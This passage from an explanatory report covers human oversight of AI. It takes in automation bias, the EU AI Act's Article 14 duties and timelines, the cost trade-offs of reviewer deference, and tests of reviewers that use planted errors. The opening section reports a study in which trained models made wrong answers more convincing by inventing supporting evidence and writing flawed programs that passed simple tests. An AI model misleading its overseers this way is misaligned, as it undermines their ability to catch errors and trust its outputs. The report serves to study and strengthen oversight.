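To measure over-reliance, Wen and colleagues looked only at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programs, it rose by 18.3 points. In the example with 50 flawed outputs, the first of these increases would let about 33 pass instead of about 21. Reviewers judged both versions without knowing which was which, so the increase came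 from wrong answers becoming more convincing rather than from reviewers becoming less careful.

A confident tone is only one possible reason people missed the errors. The trained models also selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Wen and colleagues used small models that are now well out of date, and gave people three minutes per question or ten per program. Reviewers might have caught more errors with more time, but a stronger model might have hidden them better.

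### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs and stop them.

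Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely automatically or too much on the system's output, a tendency it calls automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. Separate confirmation is a sensible precaution, but two people who both trust the system may still miss the same false match.

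These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set two dates:

- December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those in education;
- August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product rules listed in Annex I.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The rules will apply to most systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

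Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the awareness rule will achieve much on its own. They argue that the law should demand measures that actually reduce over-reliance, but providers may treat the rule as a duty to include a notice. In the experiments on warnings about AI errors, a notice sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes had no reliable effect.

The rule also names only providers, while the organisations that use a system (its *deployers*) control workload, training and the working environment. Both groups affect an AI's status, since a provider writes the on-screen text and an employer may introduce the system to staff as a senior reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers share the duty, because Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

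Enforcement will be difficult because a single decision rarely proves automation bias, and the right decision may be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider considers a hiring system fair if it selects women at 80% or more of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, below the provider's standard. An overseer might still judge the result fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only workable way to prove automation bias.

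Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite bias, undue distrust of AI, so providers may have an incentive to make overseers too suspicious. The resulting errors would harm deployers and people wrongly denied something because an overseer rejected a sound recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep humans in control of decisions.

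### When deference defeats oversight and when it helps

A person assigned to catch an AI's errors provides no real oversight if the AI's status leads them to approve whatever it produces. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". An employer can cause this unintentionally. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an organisation that treats an AI as authoritative can signal to its staff that oversight is unnecessary.

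Some deference may still be wise. Companies often adopt an AI because they expect it to outperform people, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that those same people then oversee it. Raees and Papangelis observe that someone who simply complies with a highly accurate system can perform well.

The example of 1,000 outputs supports this reply. Without a reviewer, there are 50 errors, all of them flawed outputs that pass. With a reviewer, errors also include sound outputs wrongly rejected, and the total is 59 if the reviewer sees the AI as authoritative and 110 if the reviewer sees it as lowly. If all errors are equally serious, the organisation does best without a reviewer.

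But the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. The table shows which arrangement costs the least in total, excluding the reviewer's pay.

| Cost of passing a flawed output, compared with rejecting a sound one | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.3 times | No reviewer |
| About 1.3 to 6 times | Reviewer who sees the AI as authoritative |
| More than about 6 times | Reviewer who sees the AI as lowly |

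An agent with access to a company's main database probably belongs in the last row, since one bad action could do far more harm than a hundred needless delays. A tool that suggests titles for internal memos may belong in the first row.

These boundaries depend on the AI's accuracy. If only 5 of the 1,000 outputs are flawed instead of 50, the extra caution catches one more flaw but also rejects 64 more sound outputs. The boundary between the two kinds of reviewer rises from about 6 to about 64. Deference makes more sense as a system improves, unless the remaining errors are much more serious.

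This defence of deference holds only if the AI is accurate on the cases under review. A good average record may come mostly from routine cases, while people are needed for the unusual ones. The defence also fails if higher status makes reviewers stop examining the AI's outputs rather than just lowering their threshold for accepting them.

Even where deference improves results, it doesn't provide oversight. A reviewer who always agrees lets all 50 flawed outputs pass, so an organisation that accepts deference for the sake of accuracy needs another safeguard. Human checks do sometimes work, however. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors.

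### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports already do something similar with X-ray systems that occasionally insert images of weapons or bombs into pictures of real luggage. This keeps threats from appearing too rarely on screen, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance.

For AI agents, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It reports that nobody has run, or at least published, such a test on the people who review what the monitors flag. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* also calls for testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to reject an output, since a reviewer who spots a flaw but can't stop it provides little protection.

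To measure the effect of status as well, an organisation could run the test like this:

1. Choose outputs that experts have checked thoroughly, and plant errors in some of them. The errors should include omissions, since Litvak's AI reviewers found some of those impossible to catch.
2. Randomly vary how the AI appears. Some reviewers might see "assistant" and others "senior reviewer", or the same answer with and without a monitor's approval. No reviewer should see the same output twice.
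3. Record how often reviewers accept flawed outputs, how often they reject sound ones and how long they take.
4. Give some outputs to two reviewers separately and count the flaws that both miss.

If the grander title makes reviewers accept more sound outputs and more flawed ones, it has probably lowered their threshold for acceptance. Whether that is a problem depends on how harmful it is to accept a flawed output compared with rejecting a sound one. If reviewers accept more flawed outputs but reject just as many sound ones, the title has made them worse at telling the two apart. A drop in review time would suggest that they have stopped looking closely. If two reviewers each miss 30% of flawed outputs and their errors are independent, both should miss the same flawed output about 9% of the time. In the example of shared deference, both missed it about 21% of the time.

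Smaller effects require larger tests. An organisation needs about 93 judgments of flawed outputs under each presentation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 50%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a rise from 30% to 35%, it needs about 1,400. These figures apply only if the judgments are independent, so the test has to be larger still if a few reviewers supply most of them.

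The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Airport screeners detect inserted threats more easily when the image fits poorly with the rest of the bag, and clumsy errors in a report could likewise make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to raise an alarm. A special session in which a third of the outputs are flawed would therefore probably overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. A better test adds a few errors to the normal workload over several months, with a safeguard that removes approved errors before they can do damage. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed would also give them outcome feedback.
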